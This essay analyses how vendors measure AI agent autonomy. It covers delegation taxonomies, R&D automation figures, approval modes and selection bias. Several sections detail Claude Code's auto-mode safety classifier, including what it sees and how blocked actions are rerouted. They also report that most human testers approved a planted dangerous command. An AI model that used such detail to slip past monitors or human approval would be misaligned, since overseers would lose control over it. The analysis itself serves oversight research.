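Salesforce, which sells customer management software, introduced "agentic work units" in February 2026. *RPO Exceeds $72B, Up 14% Y/Y; $15B OCF* (Salesforce, 2026) describes them as a measure of tasks accomplished by an AI agent. It reports 2.4 billion units to date across Agentforce, the company's agent platform, and Slack, its messaging product, with 57% growth from the previous quarter.

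The count depends on what qualifies as a task. The National CIO Review's *Agentforce Reaches $800 Million as Salesforce Posts Strong Q4* quotes chief executive Marc Benioff, whose examples of a unit include "a record updated" and "workflow triggered". Suppose a customer reports a new address, and an agent updates the customer's record and triggers a confirmation email. By Benioff's examples, this is two units, although the customer made one request. If the company stored the address in three records and the agent updated them all, the count would be four. Redesigning the database could therefore change the count without changing what the agent achieves for customers.

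It is also unclear from the published description whether a unit still counts when a person approved the action. A product whose agents ask permission for every update could have as many units as one whose agents never ask. The 2.4 billion figure measures volume and can't be converted into a hands-off rate.

News reports also sometimes present running totals as quarterly figures. Salesforce gives both the 2.4 billion units and its 19 trillion tokens, the pieces of text that models process, as totals to date. Verdict reported the 2.4 billion as one quarter's output, and TechBriefly (2026) did the same with the tokens. If the 57% describes growth in the running total, the quarter's output was about 0.87 billion units, roughly a third of what Verdict reported.

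Salesforce had a reasonable motive for inventing a unit. According to TechBriefly, it wanted to measure whether an agent completed a task instead of counting tokens. Token counts rise when an agent is wordy or repeats a failed step, so a count of completed tasks would be better. To check whether the unit counts completed tasks, a buyer could run a few ordinary jobs, such as the change of address, and see how many units each produces. They could then ask Salesforce how many units were produced in a single quarter with human approval and how many without.

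### Choosing from many measures

A vendor can also mislead by choosing which measures to publish, even if each one is sound. Suppose a company tracks 20 independent measures, and each has a 10% probability of rising sharply in any quarter by chance alone. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real measures from the same logs tend to move together, so the true probability is lower, but a company that picks its headline after seeing the results will still report good news more often than its product improves.

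The easiest check is to look for an earlier value of the same figure, calculated in the same way. Salesforce's unit was new, so outsiders had no figures of their own to compare with its 57%. Anthropic's claims about long runs went from a number of hours in 2025 to "for days" in 2026, so nobody can calculate a rate of improvement from them. Johnston and colleagues' thresholds are easier to check because they cover several months, though the researchers note that the February and March data is partial.

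## Translating between different categories of delegation

Some published figures describe the kind of delegation, such as the share of conversations in which a person handed over a whole task. Two such shares are comparable only if both companies sorted the same behaviour into the same categories, and a shared name doesn't guarantee this. GitKraken, which makes developer tools, and VirtusLab, a software consultancy, each have a metric called *Agent Autonomy Score*. GitKraken's depends on sessions with ten or more tool calls. VirtusLab's is the percentage of tasks that an agent takes from assignment to merging the code into the main project without any human intervention. The auth.ts job has five tool calls, so it adds nothing to GitKraken's score but can count in full towards VirtusLab's.

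For each scheme, a reader needs to know what it labels, what the labels mean, and who or what assigns them.

### Labels for what people hand over

The Anthropic Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude, sorts conversations into automation and augmentation. Automation consists of directive conversations, in which a person hands over a whole task with minimal interaction, and feedback loops, in which the person mainly passes results such as error messages back to Claude. Augmentation consists of task iteration, in which the person and Claude refine the work together; learning, in which the person wants an explanation; and validation, in which Claude checks the person's own work.

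Claude assigns the Index's labels by answering set questions about each transcript. *New building blocks for understanding AI use* (Anthropic, 2026) lists two sources, Claude.ai for consumers and Anthropic's developer interface, which mostly reflects business use. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) introduces a separate measure of how much autonomy people give Claude, so one conversation can have both a pattern and an autonomy rating.

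In its study of agents in practice, Anthropic had Claude score the autonomy of individual tool calls from 1, where the agent appears to follow explicit human instructions, to 10, where it operates independently. The levels have no fixed criteria, so Claude relies on general judgement, and Anthropic considers the scores more meaningful for comparing actions than for interpreting any single one. Sending automatic meeting reminders averages 7.6, while retrieving patient records for someone who requests them averages 3.2. The scores therefore don't measure difficulty, and an average score can't be converted into a hands-off rate.

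Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who makes decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A classifier lists the meaningful decisions in each session and attributes each one to Claude or the user. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions include which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users make about 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions.

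The user's share of all decisions depends on these two percentages and on how many decisions of each kind a session contains. With 2 planning and 18 execution decisions, the user would make 1.4 + 3.6 = 5 of the 20, or 25%. With 10 of each, the user would make 9 of the 20, or 45%.

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) labels individual messages as asking, doing or expressing. Asking means seeking information or advice, doing means wanting ChatGPT to produce something such as an email or a program, and expressing covers messages that do neither. Microsoft's *Working with AI* (2025) gives each conversation with its Bing Copilot chatbot two sets of labels from a list of work activities. The user goal is the activity a person wants help with, and the AI action is the activity the AI performs. If someone wants to know how to print a document, the user goal is to operate office equipment and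 the AI action is to teach someone to use it. Both companies use language models to assign the labels.

Workers can also label their own delegation. In a report on trends in coding with agents, Anthropic says that developers use AI in roughly 60% of their work but report being able to "fully delegate" only 0–20% of tasks. Each developer decides what "fully" means, so a developer who always reads the finished code may answer 0% even if the agent never needs help.

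### Levels that describe a product

Feng and colleagues propose five user roles, which describe how a developer designed an agent. At the collaborator level, a user can edit the agent's work directly or take over at any time. At the consultant level, the agent leads the planning, and the user can pause it and request changes but may be unable to take control. Feng and colleagues also define a user as any human or AI that issues the initial request. A subagent that consults the main agent at every step could therefore have a low level of autonomy without any human contact.

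*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) applies these levels to 30 widely used products. A product must reach at least Level 2, the collaborator level, to be included. Seven of the researchers completed the entries from public information, without testing how the agents behave. For platforms where customers build agents, they assessed the most capable version a customer could readily configure. Such a platform therefore has the same rating whether a company's agents send replies or only draft them for staff. The index is useful for finding out what a product permits, but not how much of that freedom people use.

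### Two laboratories' measures of their own research

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish figures on how much of their own research their agents do. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The levels run from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, at AL3 the AI "collaborates" by doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" by completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, and over 90%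 of the work was at AL3 or above.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), outlines the method:

1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July records, including Slack messages.
2. It organised them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how people carry out the tasks and how much AI contributes.
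4. A separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

The meaning of "26% of the work" depends on how much each category counts. If all 378 counted equally, 26% would be about 98 categories, which could take up much more or much less than 26% of staff time. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work. That figure includes the work Claude leads, so collaboration alone accounts for roughly 64%.

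OpenAI groups tasks by how long a person would need to do them and measures how often its agents succeed. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, its agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March 2026. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the article gives a "success rate" that rose from 13% to 35%.

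A success rate depends on whether "success" includes tasks in which a person stepped in. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one intervention. If the proportion were exactly half, a 35% success rate that counted only unaided tasks would mean that 70% of tasks succeeded in total. If the 35% already included tasks with interventions, only 17.5% would have succeeded unaided.

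In the same post, OpenAI uses a classifier to judge the outcomes and leaves uncertain ones out of the success rate. If 35 of 100 tasks succeed, 35 fail and 30 are uncertain, the published rate is 50%, though the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. The hours are also easy to confuse with runtime. Fortune (2026) says these tasks took agents four to eight hours, but OpenAI was estimating human time.

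OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% don't show that OpenAI has automated more of its research. The rates in OpenAI's September post cover tasks that researchers gave to agents, while Anthropic's share covers a sample of the company's model-development work. If a laboratory gave agents 500 of its 1,000 equal-sized tasks, and they finished 46% of those 500 unaided, they would have done 230 tasks, or 23% of all the work. Anthropic's 26% can also include tasks in which a supervisor stepped in, while OpenAI's 46% excludes them.

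OpenAI's September post also reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. This ratio compares agents' running time with people's working time, so it does not mean that agents do 76% of the work (3.1 ÷ 4.1). An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds a full workday to the agent total.

### Three requests under every scheme

Suppose a developer using Claude Code in auto mode makes three requests in separate sessions.

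- Fix: "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts." The agent makes five tool calls, and the developer does nothing more.
- Explain: "Why are the tests in auth.ts failing?" The agent runs the tests, reads the file and replies. The developer then repairs the code by hand.
- Redesign: "Redesign the login page." The developer sends three more messages, one asking for advice and two asking for changes.

The categories in the table come from applying the published definitions by hand. Where a scheme covers only research tasks, the requests are treated as research tasks. A company's own classifier could categorize them differently.

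| Scheme | Unit | Fix | Explain | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Session | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ten-tool-call threshold | Session | Below it | Below it | Depends on the number of calls |
| Assignment to merge | Task | Yes, if nobody touches the code before the merge | Doesn't apply | No |
| Economic Index pattern | Conversation | Automation (directive) | Augmentation (learning) | Augmentation (task iteration) |
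| Autonomy score, 1 to 10 | Tool call | Probably low | Probably low | Probably low |
| User's share of decisions | Session | Most planning, no execution | Most planning, no execution | Most planning, some execution |
| Asking, doing, expressing | Message | Doing | Asking | Three doing, one asking |
| User goal and AI action | Conversation | Both are repairing software | Repairing software; explaining a fault | Designing; designing and advising |
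| Epoch AI's level | Kind of research task | AL4 | Below AL3 | AL3 |
| OpenAI's unaided success | Research task | Yes, if the tests pass | Left out if the outcome is uncertain | No |
| Product level | Product | At least Level 2 | At least Level 2 | At least Level 2 |

The Explain session is hands-off even though the developer did the repair, so a product that mostly answers questions could have a very high hands-off rate. The Fix session is fully hands-off but probably scores low on autonomy, because the agent was following an explicit instruction and Anthropic places minor code changes at 3 to 4. The product level is the same in every column because it describes Claude Code, whatever people use it for.

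### Which labels correspond

No usage label from one company corresponds exactly to a label from another. Labels would match one-to-one only if both companies used the same scale, for example if OpenAI graded its research with Epoch AI's levels. OpenAI already uses another Epoch AI scheme to sort the tokens its agents generate into six research phases, such as designing, building and analysing, but these phases don't measure degrees of autonomy.

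| From | To | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's levels at one laboratory | The same levels at another | One to one | The definitions are identical, though the graders may differ |
| Doing | Economic Index patterns | One to many | Directive conversations, feedback loops and task iteration can all produce something for the user |
| Asking | Economic Index patterns | One to many | Most asking resembles learning, but asking for advice on a draft resembles validation |
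| Automation | Hands-off or not | One to many | A directive conversation may include approvals, and a feedback loop includes further messages |
| AL4 | OpenAI's unaided success | One to many | A supervising person may or may not step in |
| User goal and AI action | Any degree of delegation | None | The labels name kinds of work |
| Autonomy score, 1 to 10 | Any category | None | The levels have no fixed criteria |
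| Product level | Any label for actual use | None | People can use a permissive product cautiously |

A one-to-many match can still give a limit. Suppose a product reports that 40% of its conversations are directive, 20% are feedback loops, 20% are task iteration, 15% are learning and 5% are validation. Feedback loops and task iteration need at least two human messages, so no more than 60% of the conversations can be hands-off. There is no useful lower limit, because a person could have approved actions in any of the conversations.

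### Errors by the classifying model

A language model assigns most of these labels, and it makes mistakes. For a yes-or-no label, the published share p depends on the true share t, the proportion s of true cases that the model identifies, and the proportion f of other cases that it wrongly includes.

$$p = s\,t + f\,(1 - t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

Anthropic's 26% shows how much the errors could matter. The error rates below are invented.

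| AL4 work that the grader recognises | Other work wrongly graded AL4 | True share if the grader reports 26% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 20% |
| 90% | 1% | 28% |
| 70% | 1% | 36% |

Anthropic's February figure, which was below 1%, helps narrow the range. If the same grader had wrongly promoted 10% of lower-level work in February, it would have reported about 10% even if Claude led nothing. The 20% in the first row is therefore unlikely if the error rate stayed the same. The error rate may have changed, because by August about 64% of the work was at AL3, just below AL4. Regrading a tenth of that work as AL4 would raise the headline figure from 26% to about 32%.

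Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. A Claude grader may rely on summaries that Claude wrote and could repeat any overstatement of the agent's contribution. A grader model from a different company would reduce this risk but could still make other mistakes.

Vendors can check some labels against telemetry. In its June study, Anthropic found code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that its classifier labelled as creating or modifying code. The label is therefore usually right when the classifier applies it, but this check doesn't measure how many code-changing sessions the classifier missed. Telemetry also can't show who made a decision. For its classifiers in general, Anthropic reports agreement with a strong reference model on "the majority of sessions", which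 could be anywhere from just over half to nearly all.

People can also check a sample by hand. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* compared a model's sorting of 90 benchmark examples into types of work with the labels of two human annotators. Agreement was 90.9% for fields of work and 89.3% for skills. With so few examples, the true rate of agreement for fields could be anywhere from about 83% to 95%. A sample of 400 would narrow the margin to about 3 points either way. Checking agent sessions is harder, and Anthropic warns that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be treated as correct.

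### Relabelling a shared set of transcripts

Applying every scheme to the same transcripts would show how often each pair of labels occurs together, which can't be learned from the definitions alone. The public SWE-chat collection is a possible starting point because outsiders can read its transcripts, whereas privacy rules prevent even Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the customer data behind their figures. Anthropic has already run some of its classifiers on SWE-chat sessions to produce examples for its June study, and it publishes the prompt it uses to estimate complexity and human involvement.

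Researchers would first have to divide each transcript into the units each scheme uses, such as messages, tool calls or whole sessions. Each company's classifier would then label all the transcripts, and people would label a random subset using each company's definitions. If two classifiers disagree but the human labels under the two definitions agree, the likely cause is classifier error. If the human labels also disagree, the definitions probably differ.

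The resulting table could convert a published figure. Suppose that A's vendor reports that 60% of conversations are automation, while B's reports that 70% are mainly doing. In 1,000 shared transcripts, 95% of automation conversations and 45% of augmentation conversations turn out to be mainly doing. A's estimated share of doing is

$$0.6 \times 95\% + 0.4 \times 45\% = 75\%$$

On the same scale, A's figure is 5 points higher than B's, though it looked lower before conversion. Chance adds an error of about 2 points if 600 of the transcripts are automation and 400 are augmentation.

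Differences between A's users and the people in the shared set could cause a larger error. If A's augmentation conversations are mostly questions, perhaps only 20% of them are mainly doing, which lowers A's estimate to 65%, below B's. SWE-chat would be a poor basis for converting figures about office work or general chat, since its sessions all come from developers using coding agents. A's vendor could avoid this error by running B's classifier on a random sample of A's own conversations.

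## Recording each product's default settings and approval modes

Two vendors can use the same definitions and categories and still publish different figures because their products start in different modes. A default is the setting a user gets without choosing one. Many people keep it, so a vendor can raise its hands-off rate by changing the starting mode, even if the model hasn't improved and users don't trust it more.

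Research outside software has found that defaults have large effects on people's choices. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people online whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, and 82% stayed donors when they were donors by default. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Participation was 86% among people hired under the new rule and 49% among those hired in the year before it, even though the earlier group had had longer to join.

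The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose that 10% of a product's sessions come from people who deliberately choose auto mode, 15% from people who deliberately choose manual approval, and 75% from people who keep the default mode. Suppose also that 5% of manual-mode sessions and 60% of auto-mode sessions are hands-off.

| Default | Sessions in manual mode | Sessions in auto mode | Hands-off rate |
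|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 10.5% |
| Auto | 15% | 85% | 0.15 × 5 + 0.85 × 60 = 51.75% |

Changing the default raises the rate by about 41 points. The example assumes that people who keep the default behave like those who choose the mode, which may not be true.

### Claude Code's approval modes in 2026

Until March 2026, Claude Code asked for approval before every file write and shell command unless the user changed its settings. The main alternative was bypass mode, which runs almost everything unchecked. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on March 24 as a middle option. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains how it worked at launch:

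1. Claude Code runs actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. It also runs edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them later.
3. A classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something.
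4. The classifier's quick first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders only what the first flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two together blocked 0.4%.
5. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to a person.

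In the auth.ts job, the two file reads pass at the first step and the edit passes at the second, so only the two test runs reach the classifier.

Anthropic made auto mode available, and then the default, in stages. The Pro plan gained it in the week of May 18–22, 2026 (Anthropic, *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*, 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the August change to the default, and the Claude Code changelog (Anthropic, 2026) lists the September extensions.

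| Date in 2026 | Who could use auto mode | Who started in it |
|---|---|---|
| March 24 | Team plan, as a research preview | Nobody without choosing it |
| May 18–22 | Pro plan added | Nobody without choosing it |
| June 1–5 | Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms added | Nobody without choosing it |
| July 10 | All Claude Code users | Nobody without choosing it |
| August 14 | All users | New sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans |
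| September 25–28 | All users | Terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider |
| Week of October 26 | Claude apps as well | New sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans |

Enterprise customers, people using the developer interface and customers of the cloud platforms still had to opt in for about six weeks after August 14. A figure for "Claude Code in September" mixes two defaults unless it covers only one plan. The last row is a separate change, the rollout to other Claude apps that Anthropic announced on October 22.

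Even users on the same plan could start in different modes. In late September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed several cases in which a Pro user's session started in Manual mode, including older versions of Claude Code, some first sessions after an installation or upgrade, and sessions launched by a script. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, although Claude Code might ask them once whether to switch.

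Anthropic's pages give conflicting default modes for scripted runs on outside cloud providers. According to its September 29 changelog, these runs now start in auto mode, as interactive sessions do. Its current documentation still lists Manual as the starting mode for scripted runs on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms. Anyone comparing figures that include these runs should take the mode from the session logs.

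The settings files record manual mode as `default`, and Anthropic kept that value after auto mode became the built-in starting mode. An analyst who reads `default` in the logs as "the user never changed the setting" would therefore misclassify sessions that had been switched to manual mode.

### What an approval is worth

In March, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

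Consider a session with one plan and 40 permission prompts.

| | Times a person responds | Share refused | Expected refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 1 | 39% | 0.39 |
| Permission prompts | 40 | 3% | 1.2 |

Switching off the 40 approval prompts cuts a statistic such as "human interventions per session" from 41 to 1, a drop of 98%, but removes only about one refusal. If refusals were independent, about 30% of such sessions (0.97⁴⁰) would have no refusals. At March's 93% approval rate, the 40 prompts would have produced 2.8 refusals, so the number of refusals expected from 40 prompts fell by more than half in five months.

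A refusal is the only visible sign that someone exercised judgement, and an imperfect one. A person may read a command carefully and approve it because it is harmless, as most commands probably are, or may reject a plan just to ask for a different approach. To test whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

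The study suggests that the fiftieth approval provides less oversight than the first, although a count of approvals weights them equally. Its testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than developers who are. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to justify the new default.

Manual approval was also less common than the old default implied. In the same post, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers essentially equivalent, such as allowing any Python program. The 25% is a share of sessions and the other figures are shares of users, so they can't be added together.

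Auto mode can mean more checking for people with broad allow rules, because Claude Code suspends those rules while the mode is on. A user who switches from bypass mode to auto mode gains a software reviewer but, in most sessions, approves no more actions than before, so the hands-off rate would barely change.

### Modes that fix the answer in advance

If a product requires a click to approve every action, its hands-off rate is zero, however good the model is. Claude Code's manual mode allows file reads without approval, so only sessions in which the agent just reads files and answers can count as hands-off. If those make up 8% of sessions, the rate can't exceed 8%.

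Rules that pre-approve some commands raise this ceiling. If a session has n actions that would need approval, and the user's rules cover each one with probability a, the chance of a session without prompts is

$$a^n$$

For a session with 20 such actions, small differences in the rules matter a great deal.

| Share of actions the rules cover | Sessions without a prompt |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 12% |
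| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real sessions tend to repeat the same few commands, so the actual shares would be higher than these. But a company whose administrator writes a thorough list of allowed commands could still have a far higher hands-off rate than one using the same product with an empty list.

Strict settings can also push the rate up. Claude Code has a mode for scripts, `dontAsk`, that denies any action that would otherwise prompt a person. On November 6, Anthropic added a setting that does something similar in ordinary terminal sessions. Suppose a developer with no pre-approved commands gives the auth.ts job to an agent in `dontAsk` mode. The agent reads the two files, but Claude Code denies both test runs and the edit, and the agent reports that it couldn't fix anything. This session counts as hands-off because nobody approved an action or sent a second message, while a session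 in which the agent did the whole job with a single approval would not.

### Defaults in other products

Products that check actions with software don't all handle doubtful actions the same way. Thomas's *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement* describes GitHub's assisted mode, which became generally available on October 26, 2026. A language model evaluates the agent's requests to run a command, access a file path or open a web address. Requests it classes as clearly safe go ahead, and the rest wait for a person to decide. In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, the agent usually tries something else when an action is blocked.

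Whether flagged actions go to a person or back to the agent can by itself produce a large gap in autonomy statistics. Suppose two products use the same model and equally cautious reviewers, each of which flags 2% of actions. In a session with 40 reviewed actions, the chance that the reviewer flags none is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. At most about 45% of such sessions can therefore be hands-off if flagged actions go to a person, but nearly all of them can be if flagged actions go back to the agent.

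| Product | Date | Starting mode | What still reaches a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, terminal and VS Code | From September 28, 2026 | Auto, unless the user or organisation has set another | Actions under the user's "ask" rules, certain dangerous deletions, repeated blocks |
| Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans | From the week of October 26, 2026 | Auto in most apps | Little by design, since the check blocks risky actions and Claude looks for another route |
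| GitHub Copilot, command line, app and VS Code | From October 26, 2026 | Assisted only if the user or organisation selects it | In assisted mode, every request that isn't clearly safe |
| Codex | July 2026 | The mode in the user's configuration, such as the Auto preset, Auto-review or Full Access | Under the Auto preset, commands that need network access |

Anyone adding a product to this table needs its documentation from the period the figure covers, because vendors overwrite old versions. For example, the earlier and current versions of Anthropic's page on permission modes give different starting modes for an Enterprise user. If no old copy exists, the product's changelog may show when a setting changed.

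An organisation can also replace the vendor's default with its own. GitHub lets companies choose the starting mode and forbid the mode that allows everything. Anthropic reports that its customer Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. An autonomy figure from that company would reflect its administrator's choice as much as its employees' choices.

### Sandboxes, time limits and prices

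A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. Because sandboxed commands can do less damage, a product may let them run without asking. Anthropic's Claude Code has a setting that approves sandboxed commands automatically, and users can combine it with Manual mode or auto mode. The setting approves nothing extra in plan mode, where the agent only proposes changes. With the setting on, the auth.ts job needs one approval in Manual mode (for the edit) instead of three, and none in the mode that accepts edits. Two users who both report "Manual mode" can therefore get different numbers of prompts.

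Time limits affect how long an agent can run, and vendors change them without much publicity. On September 29, Anthropic began limiting Claude Code's background commands to 30 minutes by default and two hours at most. Jellyfish Research found that one agent spent over three hours waiting for a build-and-test process. If that process had been a background command, the new limit would have ended it at least an hour early, and a chart of the longest turns might have shown a decline in autonomy.

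Other limits determine when the agent must wait for a person. Since September 23, if Claude Code in auto mode asks about a dangerous deletion and nobody answers within two minutes, it denies the command and carries on. An overnight session that would once have stalled at this prompt can now continue until morning. On November 9, Anthropic raised from 10 to 20 the number of messages that one session in its desktop app can send to a user's other sessions before it waits for the user to type again.

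Prices influence how much work people are willing to hand over to agents. ITmedia reports that SlashData, a research firm, surveyed 2,063 developers in the third quarter of 2026 about what limits the autonomy they give agents. Of these developers, 34% named the difficulty of estimating a task's cost before it runs, and 7% said that nothing limits the autonomy they give. SlashData found that the three most common limits all concerned control over the agent, including what it can access and how much code it changes, rather than its ability.

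Major vendors were moving from flat subscriptions to usage-based pricing around the time of the survey. Under a flat fee, a long run that fails wastes only the developer's time. If the developer pays for every model call, the price of the same run is unpredictable, and stopping the agent at each stage becomes a sensible way to limit the bill. Runs with the same model would then be shorter and interrupted more often. However, the 34% is a share of developers who named a reason, and it doesn't measure how much less they delegate because of it. In the same survey, 15% said they would move most of their work to another tool within six months if it made costs lower or more predictable.

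On August 7, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the extra tokens that auto mode's classifier uses. A week later, auto mode became the default on most of those plans. On September 22, Anthropic changed the default model on the Pro plan from Sonnet to the more expensive Opus. A Pro user's sessions before August 7 and after September 22 therefore differ in approval mode, price and model, even if the user never opened the settings.

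### Reporting rates by mode

The settings in effect for each statistic fit into a short record. This example describes Claude Code for a Pro user working in a terminal on October 1, 2026.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting mode | Auto |
| Versions with this default | 2.1.228 or later, or 2.1.233 or later on Windows |
| Default model | Opus |
| Sandbox | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Time limit | 30 minutes for a background command, two hours at most |
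| Price of the automatic check | None |

The record of a product's defaults shows which settings users got without choosing them. The vendor should also publish the hands-off rate for each approval mode, because outsiders can't see how many people change the default. Suppose products A and B have overall hands-off rates of 62% and 47%, and their vendors also publish the rate for each mode.

| | A: sessions | A: hands-off | B: sessions | B: hands-off |
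|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 750 | 600 (80%) | 500 | 420 (84%) |
| Manual mode | 250 | 20 (8%) | 500 | 50 (10%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 620 (62%) | 1,000 | 470 (47%) |

B's rate is slightly higher in both modes, but the differences are small enough to be chance. A leads by 15 points overall because three-quarters of its sessions run in auto mode, compared with half of B's. The people who chose each mode may differ between the two products, so the rates by mode don't show which agent is more independent.

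Many vendors will publish only the overall rate R and, if asked, the share w of sessions in auto mode. A reader can then work out the auto-mode rate within limits:

$$r_{\text{auto}} = \frac{R - (1 - w)\, r_{\text{manual}}}{w}$$

The manual-mode rate must be between zero and the share of manual sessions in which the agent only reads. If that share is at most 10%, A's auto-mode rate is between 79% and 83%, and B's is between 84% and 94%. The reader can tell from three numbers per product that A's 15-point lead doesn't hold in auto mode.

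A's vendor could prevent the misunderstanding with two sentences: "In October 2026, 62% of sessions were hands-off, including 80% of auto-mode sessions and 8% of manual-mode sessions. Throughout the month, new sessions started in auto mode with the sandbox off by default."

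## Allowing for who chose the autonomous mode

In auto mode, product B's hands-off rate is 84% and product A's is 80%, but different people chose that mode in each product. Selection is the distortion that occurs when people who choose a mode or product differ from those who don't. Publishing a separate rate for each mode doesn't remove this distortion and can make it more visible.

People select themselves at three gates before their work appears in a published figure.

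- Choosing the product: a tool that sells mainly to experienced engineers starts with users who delegate more than the average office worker.
- Switching on an autonomous mode: people who trust agents, or are good at directing them, are more likely to opt in. Schulz (2025), in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, describes a University of Chicago study of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Developers with more years of experience accepted the agent's code more often, by about 6% for each standard deviation of experience.
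- Consenting to data analysis: a company may study only the accounts whose owners allow it, and people with confidential work have more reason to refuse.

### A mode that does nothing

A hypothetical product C has 400 experienced users and 600 new ones, and each runs one session. Automatic mode is optional, and 60% of experienced users and 10% of new users switch it on. In either mode, 90% of experienced users' sessions and 60% of new users' sessions succeed without rescue, meaning that nobody has to step in to repair the work.

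| | Automatic mode: sessions | Successes | Other modes: sessions | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced users | 240 | 216 (90%) | 160 | 144 (90%) |
| New users | 60 | 36 (60%) | 540 | 324 (60%) |
| All users | 300 | 252 (84%) | 700 | 468 (67%) |

C's vendor could truthfully report that sessions in automatic mode succeed 17 percentage points more often. The whole gap arises because experienced users make up 80% of the people in automatic mode but only 23% of the rest.

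Suppose the vendor then makes automatic mode the default and everyone keeps it. Now 720 of the 1,000 sessions in automatic mode succeed, so the mode's success rate falls from 84% to 72%. Each person still succeeds as often as before, but a reader who saw only the two rates might conclude that the model got worse or that the new default was a mistake.

### Experience, auto-approval and interruptions

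In Claude Code, full auto-approval rises from about 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic attributes this rise to steadily growing trust, but it could also come from less trusting users leaving.

The data covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it on February 18, 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, including weekends. The right end of the chart therefore describes very heavy users, while the left end includes people who tried the product a few times and stopped.

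Suppose 20% of new users are keen and auto-approve in 45% of their sessions, and the other 80% are cautious and auto-approve in 15%. The average is 21%. If nobody changes their habits but most cautious users leave, so that keen users make up 90% of those who reach 750 sessions, the average among those who remain is 42%. Dropout alone could produce the whole rise. It can't explain the starting point of 20%, because new users include everyone who signed up, and at that time they had to change a setting to avoid approving actions.

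Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that people who approve each action rarely need to interrupt, while people who let the agent run step in when something goes wrong. Selection could explain this rise too, if people who watch the agent closely are more likely to keep using it.

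The change of mode seems unlikely to account for the entire rise in interruptions, because the gap between modes would have to be very large. By a rough calculation that assumes auto-approve made up the same share of turns as of sessions, users would have to interrupt in 1% of turns when approving each action and in 21% when auto-approving. Experienced users probably also interrupt more often within the same mode, and Anthropic suggests one reason may be that they take on harder tasks.

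### More pull requests and fewer harmful actions

When Anthropic announced the new default, it said that auto-mode users at Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposals to merge code into a project, but it did not explain how it made the comparison. Product C's mode has no effect, yet users who opted in ship 26% more pull requests per person than the rest, assuming each successful session yields one.

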